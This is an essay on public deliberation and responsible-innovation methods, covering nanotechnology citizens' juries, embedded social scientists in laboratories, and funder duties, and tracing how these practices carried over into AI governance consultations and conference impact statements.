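Sources disagree about how many people took part. Hamlett and colleagues give 74, while a brochure from the Arizona State centre gives 86. According to *Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb, 2011), the organisers selected 89 people, 85 came to the first meeting and 73 of those completed the final questionnaire. Dropout probably explains the difference, since 86 is close to the number who started and 74 to the number who finished.

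The six reports overlapped a good deal. All six panels worried about whether regulation would be effective and wanted more public information, including further panels. Five wanted fair access to enhancements, and five wanted funders to put treating disease before enhancement. Four wanted ethicists to have a formal part in decisions, and three wanted to protect the right to refuse an enhancement. However, the panels did not reach these views independently, because they had all read the same document, questioned the same experts and talked to one another online.

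The organisers surveyed panellists before and after. The share who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 82 to 66 per cent. But on a separate question about risks and benefits, the share who thought the benefits would be greater doubled from 23 to 46 per cent.

The second question let people say they had no opinion, which explains why these results look contradictory. Before the forum 55 per cent did so, and afterwards 3 per cent did. Among those with an opinion, the share expecting greater benefits barely changed, from about 51 to 47 per cent, while the share expecting greater risks rose from about 13 to 29 per cent. Most panellists started without a settled view and ended with one, but their views differed, so it would be misleading to quote only the fall or only the rise.

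Opinions on particular products moved more clearly:

| Imagined product | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implant that detects disease early | 89% | 89% | 1% | 3% |
| Bionic eyes that magnify and zoom | 32% | 29% | 14% | 36% |
| Brain implant that supplies information during sleep | 37% | 26% | 27% | 40% |
| Drug that prevents prisoners from escaping | 34% | 26% | 41% | 51% |
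| Brain-to-brain communication | 31% | 11% | 30% | 51% |

Support stayed high for the one product with an obvious medical purpose. For the other products, people who had been unsure mostly moved towards opposition, and some supporters changed their minds. Average enthusiasm for government spending on enhancement research also fell, from 7.3 to 6.3 on an 11-point scale. Even so, 98 per cent of panellists were hopeful about the technologies both before and after.

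The panellists' average score on six factual questions rose from 4.0 to 5.3. Cobb also checked whether the groups had ended up holding their original views more strongly, a known danger of group discussion, and found little sign of it. He warned that this might be because few people had strong feelings about enhancement to begin with. A panel on abortion or immigration could behave differently.

The organisers had no comparison group of similar people who did not take part, so some of the changes may have come from reading the document at home. Cobb thought it unclear whether a month of deliberation worked better than something cheaper. The organisers had turned away most of the 350 or so applicants, and could have found out fairly easily by sending some of them the document and surveying them too.

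### Recommendations that nobody has to answer

The American panels had no more influence on policy than the British jury. The organisers had promised only to circulate the panels' reports as widely as possible, and briefed a congressional group a year later. After the forum, panellists felt more capable of taking part in politics but slightly less able to affect what government did, a drop of about 0.2 points on a scale from 2 to 10. A civic exercise is supposed to have the opposite effect, and Cobb thought the lack of any link to policy probably explained the drop.

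The usual reply is that organisers can arrange the link to policymaking in advance. In Denmark, the Board of Technology took citizens' reports to parliament. Gavelin and colleagues studied six British projects on nanotechnology and recommended that institutions reply formally within a reasonable time, explaining what they would take forward, what they would not, and why. In their *Response to CST two-year review of progress on Government actions* (2006), the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering asked for officials to be involved even earlier, by helping to set the objectives of each dialogue.

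One British funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, came close to doing this in 2008, when it held a public dialogue before settling the terms for funding research on nanotechnology in healthcare. It had already taken part in a small experiment in 2006, in which members of the public, scientists and its own staff discussed what role the public should play in its decisions. In the 2008 dialogue, forty-four people in four British cities met twice to discuss six possible directions for the research.

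The participants liked technologies that would prevent illness or detect it early, especially those that helped people look after their own health. They were much less keen on "theranostics", in which a single device or particle diagnoses and treats a disease, because it seemed to take decisions away from patients and doctors. The council used these views in writing its call for proposals, which favoured prevention and diagnosis and gave theranostics low priority.

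This is the clearest case in nanotechnology of a public dialogue affecting how a funder spent its money. Unlike NanoJury, it had a decision to inform, a deadline and several options the council was willing to choose between. But its influence was limited, because the council had already decided to spend the money on nanotechnology and also took advice from researchers and doctors. Nobody asked the participants whether cleaner housing or more nurses would do more for people's health than nanotechnology.

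### Who chooses the question

Organisers can influence the result of a consultation by choosing the subject, the documents and the witnesses. Singh observed that when the NanoJury jurors discussed young people, the organisers helped them find the witnesses they wanted. For the discussion of nanotechnology, the organisers chose the witnesses themselves, and in his view the jurors had little more than a passive role.

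Singh's sympathies were with the jurors and Jones was close to the scientists, but both thought the facilitators had a great deal of control. Jones, who found the exercise one of the most stressful of his career, wrote that facilitators have "immense power". He respected the lead facilitator's skill but thought the facilitator's strong political views made life difficult for the scientists.

An oversight panel whose members disagree with one another is a partial remedy. NanoJury's panel included both supporters and critics of nanotechnology, and the jurors endorsed neither the moratorium that one witness proposed nor the government's existing approach. Such a panel can stop organisers from choosing only friendly witnesses, but it can do little about the choice of subject, which the organisers have usually made before they appoint the panel.

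Letting participants choose the subject solves that problem but creates another. The jurors' first topic was crime and young people, and Singh complained that most of the scientists and policymakers listened only to the discussions of nanotechnology. He concluded that "it doesn't matter how far you move upstream if the stream is polluted", meaning that research may begin from the wrong needs. He proposed starting from a community's problems and then asking whether technology could help. That would suit a local health project better than a national research council, which has to make decisions about nanotechnology even if participants don't raise it.

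French protesters took the objection much further. In October 2009, France's National Commission for Public Debate began a series of 17 public meetings on nanotechnology around the country. A Grenoble group called Pièces et Main d'Œuvre argued that the debate was a sham because the government had already committed large sums to the field, including a major research centre in Grenoble. Its slogan was "to participate is to accept". Protesters shouted down speakers at several meetings, and the commission cancelled some of the remaining ones or moved them online, where it could keep control.

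The protesters had a point that the debate came too late. A French law of August 2009 had already set the goal of making companies declare the nanomaterials they made or imported, so one of the main regulatory questions was largely settled before the first meeting. A debate about whether to develop nanotechnology at all would have had to take place several years earlier. But the disruption also silenced people who wanted to speak, including some critics of the technology, and gave them no other way to influence policy.

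A recruited panel in a private room is harder to disrupt than an open meeting. That makes panels attractive to organisers, but determined opponents may never get in. The American organisers tried to exclude people with a strong personal or campaigning interest in the subject. This probably made the discussion calmer but also left out those who cared most.

### Imaginary products and willing volunteers

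Early consultation also asks people to judge technologies that do not exist. According to Soft Machines, one NanoJury member said that parts of the field were so far in the future that "even the scientists aren't sure" how they would turn out. People who gave an opinion about a brain implant in 2008 were judging a written description, and a different description might have led them to a different opinion.

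People can still judge what a technology is for. Participants in the healthcare dialogue could say that they wanted a doctor involved without knowing how a particle would carry a drug. The American panellists consistently distinguished between treating disease and improving on health. These judgements about purpose and control may well hold if the technical details change. Judgements about risk are less reliable at this stage because the evidence is not yet available.

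Cobb found that how much panellists knew did not explain what they thought or how their views changed. This weakens the claim that deliberation works by giving people better information, although the factual questions may have had little to do with the opinions. Knowing the definition of nanoscience, for example, hardly helps anyone decide who should pay for a bionic eye.

The last common objection is that volunteers are unrepresentative of the public. Of the American panellists, 44 per cent were Democrats, compared with 36 per cent of the public, and 9 per cent were Republicans, compared with 27 per cent. Thirty-one per cent had been to graduate school, compared with 9 per cent nationally. The organisers tried and failed to attract more applicants who were not Democrats.

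The group became a little more typical as people dropped out, since nearly all those who left were white and they tended to be richer and better educated. Organisers can get a more representative panel by inviting random addresses and then choosing among those who accept to match the population by age, education and politics. Even then, most people decline, and those who give up two weekends to discuss technology are probably more interested in it than those who don't. Such a panel can show what a varied group of people thinks after studying a question, but it is a poor way to estimate how many people in the country hold each view.

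### The older roots of AI panels

The organisers of public consultations on nanotechnology used existing methods. Ned Crosby developed the citizens' jury in the United States in the 1970s, and Danish officials held their first consensus conference on technology in 1987. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed deliberative polling in 1988. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced material, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Participants do not have to agree on anything or write a report.

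A similar panel on AI may therefore not derive from the nanotechnology panels. Many of the best-known AI exercises come from deliberative polling or newer online tools, and no known citation, person or institution connects them with NanoJury or the American forum. The AI and nanotechnology exercises are parallel practices that share some earlier origins.

Britain has documented cases of early public consultation carrying over from nanotechnology to artificial intelligence, mainly through institutions. The Royal Society, which had called for early debate on nanotechnology in 2004, commissioned a public dialogue on machine learning in 2016 as part of its inquiry into the subject. The polling company Ipsos MORI surveyed the public and held discussions in several English towns and cities. Only 9 per cent of those surveyed had heard the term "machine learning", though most knew of some of its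 uses. The Society had described similar conditions for nanotechnology, with low public awareness and many decisions still to be made.

People moved between the fields as well. Jack Stilgoe of Responsible AI UK had worked on the Nanodialogues, four experiments in upstream engagement, including the research council's in 2006. David Winickoff, who helped guide the OECD's work on anticipatory governance, had led the Berkeley site of the American forum.

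### Companies ask the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for an AI model. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on each other's. Its software looks for groups of people with similar voting patterns.

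The organisers turned the most widely supported statements into a "public constitution". About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more emphasis on balanced and objective answers and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitution. They performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the one with the public constitution showed less social bias.

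Anthropic treated the exercise as research and did not release the public model. But it added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the constitution it used for Claude 3, released in March 2024. So the public had a small, traceable effect on a product that millions of people used. In January 2026 the company published a completely different and much longer constitution, which its own staff wrote.

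In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in 19 countries about its Model Spec, a document setting out how its models should behave. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of a series of contentious requests and explained their choices. OpenAI then used an AI model to work out which answers best fitted the document, and used disagreements with the participants' rankings to propose changes.

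OpenAI published the results in August 2025. Participants mostly agreed with the document, and the company adopted some of the changes and rejected or postponed others. For instance, it declined to allow more political content tailored to individual users, because of the danger of large-scale political targeting. Participants worked alone and never heard one another's arguments, so the exercise was much closer to a survey than to a citizens' jury. Yet OpenAI explained which proposals it had rejected and why, which the British government did not do for the NanoJury jurors.

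In 2023, Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford University ran a deliberative poll for Meta in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. In November 2025 it held a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or making purchases. About 500 people in the United States and India took part, and the sponsors included Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal and the AI company Cohere.

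Participants in the 2025 forum were more willing to let agents handle low-risk tasks than medical or financial ones, and they wanted users to approve important actions. Sharing the exercise among several companies makes it harder for any one sponsor to shape the questions to suit its own product. But none of the companies had promised to follow the results, and it would be hard to show that an agent asks for approval because of the forum, since engineers had good reasons to build in that step anyway.

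All of these exercises were about how AI should behave once it exists. They did not cover how quickly to develop it, who should own it or what it should be for, the questions Wilsdon and Willis most wanted the public to discuss. A company has little reason to fund a panel that might recommend that it stop developing AI.

### Governments ask the public

Governments can ask broader questions and have the power to act on the answers. In 2024, for example, Taiwan's digital ministry consulted the public about fraudsters who were using AI to make advertisements in which celebrities appeared to recommend investments. It texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, and 447 people joined an online deliberation in groups of about ten. They strongly supported requiring platforms to verify who was behind an advertisement and holding platforms responsible for losses if they did not. That July, the legislature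 passed an anti-fraud law with similar requirements.

As with the British healthcare dialogue, officials had a decision to make and were willing to listen. The government was already worried about fraud and might have passed much the same law without the panel, but public support made it easier to impose duties on large foreign companies. The consultation came early enough to influence the law, although fraud was already widespread by then.

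In October 2025, Canada's government gave the public a month to comment on a new national AI strategy, while an appointed group of experts prepared separate advice. The government received more than 11,300 responses, used AI models to help sort them, and published a summary in early 2026. Critics objected that a month was too short and that the expert group was too close to industry, and civil-society organisations set up a separate "People's Consultation on AI".

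An open questionnaire reaches far more people than a citizens' jury, but respondents choose whether to take part, so the results overrepresent those who already care about the subject. Respondents also do not question experts or hear from people who disagree with them. The Canadian exercise was useful for collecting arguments and learning who was worried about what, but it could not show what a cross-section of Canadians would conclude after studying the subject. A panel of a few dozen randomly chosen people might have shown that at modest cost.

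### Whether AI can still be upstream

More than a billion people already use AI. A consultation on today's chatbots cannot be upstream by Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon's definition, because it comes after both significant applications and considerable controversy. AI also does not meet the academies' three conditions from 2004 very well. Investors have committed enormous sums, and the public has heard a great deal about the technology. AI partly meets the condition that the more radical effects are still hypothetical, because the effects of much more capable systems remain uncertain.

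However, Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon also warned against taking the river metaphor too literally. Technologies do not move in one direction from laboratory to shop, because companies keep changing their products and people find uses that the makers did not expect. Asking whether a particular decision is still open is therefore more useful than asking whether AI as a whole is upstream. A school system that has not yet bought AI tutors can consult parents and pupils in time to change its mind. A health service can likewise consult patients before it uses AI to decide which of them see a doctor first.

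People who already use AI can speak from experience, but someone who uses a chatbot every day may have come to depend on it and find it hard to imagine doing without it. Organisers would therefore be wise to recruit people who avoid AI as well as those who like it.

The largest decision that remains at least partly open is whether to build AI far more capable than people. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing such systems until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including prominent AI researchers. The statement would give the public a veto over a technology before it exists, which is more than Wilsdon and Willis asked for. It does not specify how to establish public agreement. An opinion poll,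 a referendum and a citizens' panel could easily produce different results, and the companies building the systems operate in only a few of the countries that would be affected.

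## Social scientists in laboratories and duties on researchers

A public panel can advise on what research to fund, but scientists then make hundreds of smaller decisions without the public present, such as which materials to use, which experiments to drop and how to dispose of waste. In the 2000s, social scientists and research funders tried two ways of bringing wider concerns into those decisions: placing a social scientist in the laboratory, and requiring researchers to write about the possible consequences of their work before they could get funding or, later, publish.

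### Between the funder and the shop

Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham added a stage to the river metaphor in *Midstream Modulation of Technology*. In the midstream, researchers decide how to do work that funders have already authorised, before customers and regulators decide whether to adopt the results. Midstream modulation means making small changes to the researchers' decisions to take account of wider concerns. The word "modulation" came from Arie Rip, who doubted that anyone could do much more than nudge a process with so much momentum of its own.

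Part of the case for intervening midstream, while research is under way, is that it responds to Collingridge's dilemma. Researchers at the bench know more about the technology than its funders did, and they can still change more of it than regulators can.

Fisher and colleagues also explained why scientists seldom use this opportunity. Engineers learn to leave broad social questions out of a problem so that they can solve it, and a discussion with the public may do little to help them choose a catalyst. The method therefore starts from decisions researchers are already making.

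### Four questions about a catalyst

Erik Fisher developed the method over 33 months as an "embedded humanist" in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado, Boulder. For twelve weeks he worked closely with three graduate engineers, regularly taking each through a current decision under four headings. *Laboratory Engagements* (Fisher 2008) describes an engineer who wanted to grow carbon nanotubes inside a very thin fibre, which requires a catalyst to start the growth.

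| Part of the decision | What it covers | The engineer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | The problem or chance that calls for a decision | Could nanotubes grow inside a fibre? |
| Considerations | Whatever favours or limits a choice | The fibre was awkwardly small and nobody knew of a use for the result, but why not try? |
| Alternatives | The options the researcher can see | At first only ferrocene, an iron compound; later perhaps ferrofluid, a liquid containing tiny magnetic particles |
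| Outcome | What the researcher did and what came of it | The ferrocene experiment failed, and the ferrofluid one began to work |

The engineer had called ferrocene "messy", and could avoid it by using ferrofluid. A doctoral dissertation from August 2007 reports nanotubes grown on quartz with ferrofluid as the catalyst, including inside fibres as narrow as 50 micrometres. So a conversation that touched on safety also helped save a failing experiment. One of the three engineers was responsible for all the safety-related changes that Fisher recorded: the new catalyst, a different way of disposing of waste, a modified experimental set-up and some written safety rules.

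Fisher recorded no such changes by the other two engineers, though by his measure all three became more aware of how their decisions might have gone differently. According to *nanotechnology and society*, a short summary of the study, he never tried to change a decision, only to make the engineers aware that they could change it. That makes it less likely that the engineer who did make changes was simply obeying him. But someone whose first catalyst has failed will usually look for another one, whether or not a humanist is present.

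### Twenty laboratories and more

The National Science Foundation then paid for a larger test, Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR). Ten doctoral students each spent time in two laboratories, twenty in all, according to the project's annual report, *STIR* (Fisher and Guston 2012). Each student's two laboratories did similar research in different places, usually different countries. Others later joined, and the grant database Grantome lists a final total of 30 studies in 13 countries, in fields including nanotechnology, synthetic biology and neuroscience.

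At the start, the students often met the objection that one laboratory director made to Shannon Conley, a political scientist: "We don't really make decisions around here." A researcher whom Conley had taken through the four headings exclaimed at the end of a session, "I guess this really is a decision!" Fisher and Guston consider this shift typical and a first step towards doing anything differently.

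Some researchers did do things differently. In Britain, Paul Ellwood worked with a researcher studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. Tests of the wet cycle had found none. The idea of testing the dry cycle came up in a session with Ellwood, and the results were much more revealing. This may be the programme's most useful change, since particles left on plates could get into people's food.

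In an environmental engineering laboratory, Bastien Miorin, a master's student, started a discussion of how the group disposed of its nanomaterials. One researcher called the discussion "a waste of time" and dismissed the idea that the public might be concerned. Soon afterwards, the same researcher stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal waste and called a meeting on whether they counted as hazardous, but the group could not work it out. He came to think that such discussions were worth having because they could expose gaps in policy that nobody outside a laboratory would notice.

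The STIR students measured change by comparing what researchers said and did over the weeks, using interviews, observation and session records. They looked for three stages, described in *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, a later study using the same method. In de facto modulation, social assumptions affect a decision without the researcher noticing. In reflexive modulation, the researcher notices them, and in deliberate modulation, the researcher changes something as a result. Miorin's researcher went through all three if he first used the ordinary bin out of habit, then realised that the habit was based on a guess about safety, and then stopped using the bin.

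The weakness of this measure is that the person hoping for a change also holds the conversations and classifies the results. A researcher who starts to talk about "decisions" may see the work differently, or may just have picked up the visitor's vocabulary. Changes in waste disposal or experimental design are better evidence because other people can check them.

### Lab coats and a mouse gene

One of the ten students, Schuurbiers, did use a comparison group. In *What happens in the Lab* (2011), he studied eight doctoral students in molecular biology, four at Delft in the Netherlands and four at Arizona State. He followed half of them for twelve weeks, spending 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory, and interviewed the other half only at the beginning and end. With four people in each group, the comparison could reveal only a very large effect, and his best evidence comes from the conversations.

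Some of what the students learned was what Schuurbiers calls first-order learning, which stays within people's existing aims and values. One student found a calculation error while preparing to explain his work. At one group's final meeting, Schuurbiers pointed out that people who wore gloves to protect themselves from a toxic chemical would then open cupboards with the same gloves on. A fierce argument followed, partly about lab coats, which the rules required but almost nobody wore. A few days later, several people had started wearing lab coats again. One had wanted to for some time but was afraid of how others would react, and put his on when he saw a colleague wearing one.

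Second-order learning means questioning the values themselves. A student at Delft had to choose between putting a human gene or a mouse gene into a microorganism. He had discussed only technical reasons with his supervisors, but he admitted to Schuurbiers that using human DNA bothered him, and they then discussed whether a gene is anything more than a chemical sequence. Other students believed that nobody can predict which research will be useful, so funders should not demand usefulness. Schuurbiers asked how a funder with limited money should choose, and they conceded that it would need some standard. Schuurbiers counts these discussions as a success, although they led to no visible change in the research.

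Eighteen months after Schuurbiers left, the director of his second laboratory said that the only changes that had lasted were those connected with a student's own reasons for doing the research. If that is true in general, the method works best where safety or public benefit coincides with the researcher's interests, as it did with the ferrofluid. It would do much less for a concern that could keep a researcher from publishing.

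### A risk register in the application

A funder can require every applicant to consider the effects of their research without sending anyone to a laboratory. In 2009 Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which had held the dialogue on nanotechnology in healthcare the year before, invited proposals for using nanoscience to capture and use carbon dioxide. Applicants had to include a risk register in which they listed the possible effects of their research on health, the environment and society, judged how serious and uncertain each risk was, and named someone to manage it.

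Richard Owen and Nicola Goldberg studied the pilot and found that applicants wrote mostly about familiar hazards, such as handling nanoparticles safely in the laboratory, and much less about what might follow if the technology succeeded. A team with a new carbon-absorbing powder, for example, could easily promise to use masks and fume cupboards, but would find it harder to say what would happen if power companies used cheap carbon capture as a reason to keep burning coal. Some teams went further and planned to study the whole life cycle of their materials or to involve the public.

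The register had a limited effect on which proposals were funded. The assessment panel used it as a secondary criterion, after scientific quality, so it could help the panel choose between proposals of similar merit but was unlikely to stop an excellent one from being funded. Applicants also rated their own risks while asking for a grant, which gave them a reason to list risks they could control.

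### A balloon and a framework

The council soon attached a much stronger condition to SPICE, a British study of whether particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Its engineers planned to test part of the equipment by pumping water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above the ground. The water was harmless, but the test would have been a step towards a technology that might alter the climate of every country.

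The council made the test subject to a stage-gate, a review by a panel that a project must pass before it continues. The SPICE team had to show that the test was safe and complied with regulations. It also had to explain the test's purpose clearly, describe possible future uses and find out what the public and other interested groups thought. In June 2011 the panel was satisfied about safety and regulation but wanted more work on the other requirements, and the council postponed the test. The team cancelled it in 2012, citing the lack of rules for this kind of research and a dispute over a patent application. The modelling and laboratory work continued.

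Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten used SPICE as the main case in their 2013 paper on a framework for responsible innovation, which became the standard statement of the idea. They drew on anticipatory governance and on the questions that people had raised in British public dialogues about science, many of which concerned a technology's purpose as well as its risks. The framework has four dimensions:

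- **Anticipation:** researchers and institutions consider what might happen, including effects nobody intends.
- **Reflexivity:** they examine their own assumptions and commitments.
- **Inclusion:** they bring in the public and others with a stake in the work.
- **Responsiveness:** they change course in the light of what they learn.

The first three resemble the foresight, integration and engagement of anticipatory governance. The paper lists placing social scientists in laboratories as one technique for reflexivity. Responsiveness adds an explicit requirement that something should change, which had been the risk register's weakest point.

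Later in 2013 the council turned the framework into a policy with four verbs: Anticipate, Reflect, Engage, Act. It expected the researchers it funded to follow the policy but deliberately did not prescribe how. A mathematician and a robotics team could therefore do different things, but it was hard to say that anybody had failed to comply. The council has since expected the doctoral training centres it funds, including those in AI, to teach responsible innovation. The framework thus reached British AI research directly through a funder, in addition to the route through Brundage's dissertation.

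### The European code of conduct

The European Commission had tried a different kind of duty in February 2008, when it recommended a code of conduct for nanoscience and nanotechnology research. Its seven principles covered research's meaning to the public, sustainability, precaution, inclusiveness, excellence, innovation and accountability. Under the accountability principle, researchers and their organisations were to remain accountable for the effects of their work on present and future generations. Many scientists disliked this, since researchers can hardly foresee everything others will do with their published results.

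Some of the guidelines listed research that people should not do. Funders were not to support research that could violate fundamental rights or ethical principles, such as work on artificial viruses that might cause disease. Researchers were to avoid deliberately putting nano-objects into the human body, food or toys until studies of long-term safety were available.

But the code was voluntary, with no inspections or penalties, so it depended on people at least reading it. NanoCode, an EU-funded project that later consulted researchers and companies about the code, found that few of them knew it well.

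AI policy repeated the pattern on a larger scale. Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021), in *Good governance as a response to discontents*, examined 49 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018 and found enthusiasm for ethics codes but caution about regulation. Policymakers often warned that technical uncertainty made regulation risky, but hardly ever raised the same problem about codes. Ulnicane and colleagues also report that several AI ethicists suspect companies of promoting voluntary ethics to delay binding rules.

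### Ethics inside the Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project is the clearest case of social scientists working within a large computing project under this framework. It ran from 2013 to 2023, cost about €600 million, and built brain simulations, robots with simulated nervous systems and computers modelled on neurons. From the start it had its own ethics and society programme. A group at King's College London carried out foresight, philosophers at Uppsala studied concepts such as consciousness, the Danish Board of Technology organised public engagement, and a team at De Montfort University in Leicester helped scientists deal with ethical problems. These roles closely matched the British council's four verbs, which the programme explicitly adopted.

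This transfer is documented and happened through both citations and people. Bernd Stahl, who led the De Montfort team, has also co-written with Ulnicane and helped run a British observatory for responsible innovation in computing. The Danish Board had checked the background document for the American citizens' forum on nanotechnology.

The programme worked on a larger scale than Fisher's method. It involved more than a hundred institutions and could not follow every student at the bench, so each scientific division named an ethics rapporteur to pass problems back and forth. Its social scientists also interviewed researchers and held workshops with them. In 2018 the programme published an opinion on political, security, intelligence and military uses of brain research. It recommended asking about such uses throughout a project, because research with no military funding may still have military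 applications.

The largest challenge to the project came from neuroscientists, hundreds of whom signed an open letter in July 2014 that criticised its narrow scientific aims and its management, and threatened to boycott it. The project changed its leadership structure after mediation. The ethics programme had been running for less than a year, so it would be unfair to blame it for not preventing the dispute. But the ethics staff were part of the project and relied on its budget, so they could not threaten to withdraw as easily as the neuroscientists could.

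### What AI researchers wrote about their impact

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI conferences, similarly required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical questions and future effects on society, good or bad. Authors who thought this did not apply to their work could write that instead.

Almost all of the roughly 1,900 accepted papers complied in some form, and a minority used the exemption. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read a sample of 300 statements. These covered privacy, bias, jobs and the environment, but also technical benefits such as greater efficiency. Some suggested ways to reduce harm, often for other people to carry out. *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* (Katzman, Dillahunt and Green, 2025) summarises later research with similar findings. Computer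 scientists may mention harms but rarely propose or adopt remedies, and many believe that their design choices make no difference to what happens later. The laboratory director who told Conley that nobody there made decisions expressed a similar view.

The statement could affect acceptance, but seldom did. Of more than 9,000 submissions in 2020, thirteen papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics reviewers. The conference rejected four of them on ethical grounds and accepted seven conditionally, requiring changes such as discussing risks more clearly or removing a problematic dataset.

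In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist. In the version used in recent years, authors state whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society, answering yes, no or not applicable, and add a short justification. The conference rejects papers without a checklist, but answering "no" is not in itself a reason for rejection. NeurIPS is therefore stricter than in 2020 about filling in the form, but less strict about thinking through consequences. The International Conference on Machine Learning still asks for a statement but offers authors a ready-made one, which says that their work may have many consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

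The NeurIPS duty resembles the practice of the nanotechnology programmes, but it came from two sources that did not depend on them. In 2018 a group of computer scientists led by Brent Hecht proposed that reviewers should expect papers to discuss negative effects, because the group thought their field dwelt on the benefits. American science funders had also asked about "broader impacts" since the 1990s.

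Katzman and colleagues build explicitly on anticipatory governance, citing a 2008 chapter by Daniel Barben, Fisher, Cynthia Selin and Guston. They propose four stages for AI developers: planning, foresight, action and governance, and evaluation. As an example, they imagine the US Department of Veterans Affairs offering a chatbot to veterans who are waiting to see a counsellor. In a narrow review, reviewers might look only for harmful replies. In a wider one, they would also ask whether officials might later cite heavy use of the chatbot as a reason to cut counselling, and the department would commit before the launch not to do so. The proposal is sensible, but they do not test it on a development team.

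### Stanford's condition on grants

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review is closer to the risk register, but controls funding more strictly. Researchers who apply to a participating grant programme write a statement of the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of staff from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes or a discussion. The university does not release the grant until the researchers have completed the process.

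In its first year the panel reviewed 41 AI proposals. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, misuse, and datasets that left some groups out. The organisers then surveyed 26 researchers. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58 per cent said it had influenced the design of their project. With so few respondents, the true share could plausibly be between 37 and 77 per cent. The researchers were also reporting on their own behaviour to colleagues who had designed the scheme.

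Even so, this is a better result than NeurIPS is likely to get from a checklist, probably largely because of timing. A team that has not started its research can still recruit different participants or collect different data, whereas authors submitting a finished paper can do little except describe the problem.

The Stanford organisers presented their review as filling a gap left by institutional review boards, the committees that protect people who take part in experiments. Under American rules, these boards should not consider how applying the knowledge gained might affect public policy in the long run. The review's design therefore comes from medical ethics, and it counts as a parallel practice because it has no known link to nanotechnology.

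### Adjusting a project or stopping it

Critics object that these methods improve projects without asking whether anyone should carry them out. Fisher's four headings begin with an opportunity that the researcher has already accepted. Someone using them in a laboratory designing an addictive app could help its engineers write cleaner code and store data more safely without making the app less addictive. The visitor's presence might even make the laboratory look more responsible than it was.

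Fisher and colleagues accept the premise. They define midstream decisions as decisions about how to do research that somebody else has authorised, and they reply that midstream modulation works best alongside public engagement, technology assessment and other methods. Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, made a similar point in a commentary on Schuurbiers's study. He found the results promising, but thought that further progress depended on taking funders and affected members of the public through comparable exercises.

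The reply is reasonable as long as the other methods exist and have some force, but in nanotechnology most public panels had no power over research. Some evidence suggests that laboratory visits can also lead to larger questions. In an American laboratory, the philosopher Federica Lucivero noticed that the group was using two contradictory visions to justify its long-term research. When she told the group, the director suggested that it might be time to reconsider the agenda. This was only a suggestion, however, and as a guest she might not have been able to stay long if she had pressed the point too hard.

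Duties on applicants are less open to the objection because a funder can refuse to pay. The stage-gate for SPICE included questions about the technology's purpose, and it held up an experiment that posed no physical danger. The Stanford panel had similar power over funding but used it mainly to improve projects. Whether a duty can stop a project therefore depends on which questions the funder asks and whether it is willing to stop the project because of the answers. Katzman and colleagues want developers to consider abandoning a system if they cannot reduce its risks enough, but a company that has already spent heavily on the system will find that very hard.

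### Getting into a company

Most leading AI models come from companies, to which duties designed for universities barely apply. A company that pays for its own research needs no grant from a British research council or Stanford. Its staff must fill in the NeurIPS checklist only when they submit a paper there, and companies often announce their most important models in reports they publish themselves.

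Social scientists can work inside a company if it agrees to have them. *Legislating the Laboratory* (Phelps and Fisher, 2011) examined whether the demands to promote nanotechnology and to be careful with it competed in the daily work of a nanomaterials company. But STIR's researchers were guests, and a small materials firm has fewer secrets to protect than a company training a frontier model. No leading AI company is known to have given an independent social scientist the access Schuurbiers had, with regular hours beside the researchers, a place at their meetings and freedom to publish.

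Outside specialists test some models before release, under agreements with the companies. They mostly see a nearly finished system, so their work is closer to inspection than to midstream modulation. They may find that a model gives dangerous advice, but they were not present when its developers chose the training data.

Companies also employ their own ethicists and social scientists, who can attend the meetings but have less protection. In December 2020 Google forced out Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and Gebru said she had been fired. In 2023 Microsoft closed a team that had worked with product designers on ethics, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. A visiting researcher paid by a university would be harder to silence, provided the right to publish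 was put in writing before the visit.

Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), who all worked at the software company Salesforce, gave a reason for not leaving the matter to developers. Drawing on the literature of responsible innovation, they argued in *Pretrained AI Models* that competition to top public rankings of model performance creates a momentum that makes it particularly hard for AI researchers to step back and judge their own work. They also pointed out that users keep changing a model after its release by training it further for new tasks. Someone embedded with the original developers would miss those later decisions, many of them made in small firms or at home.

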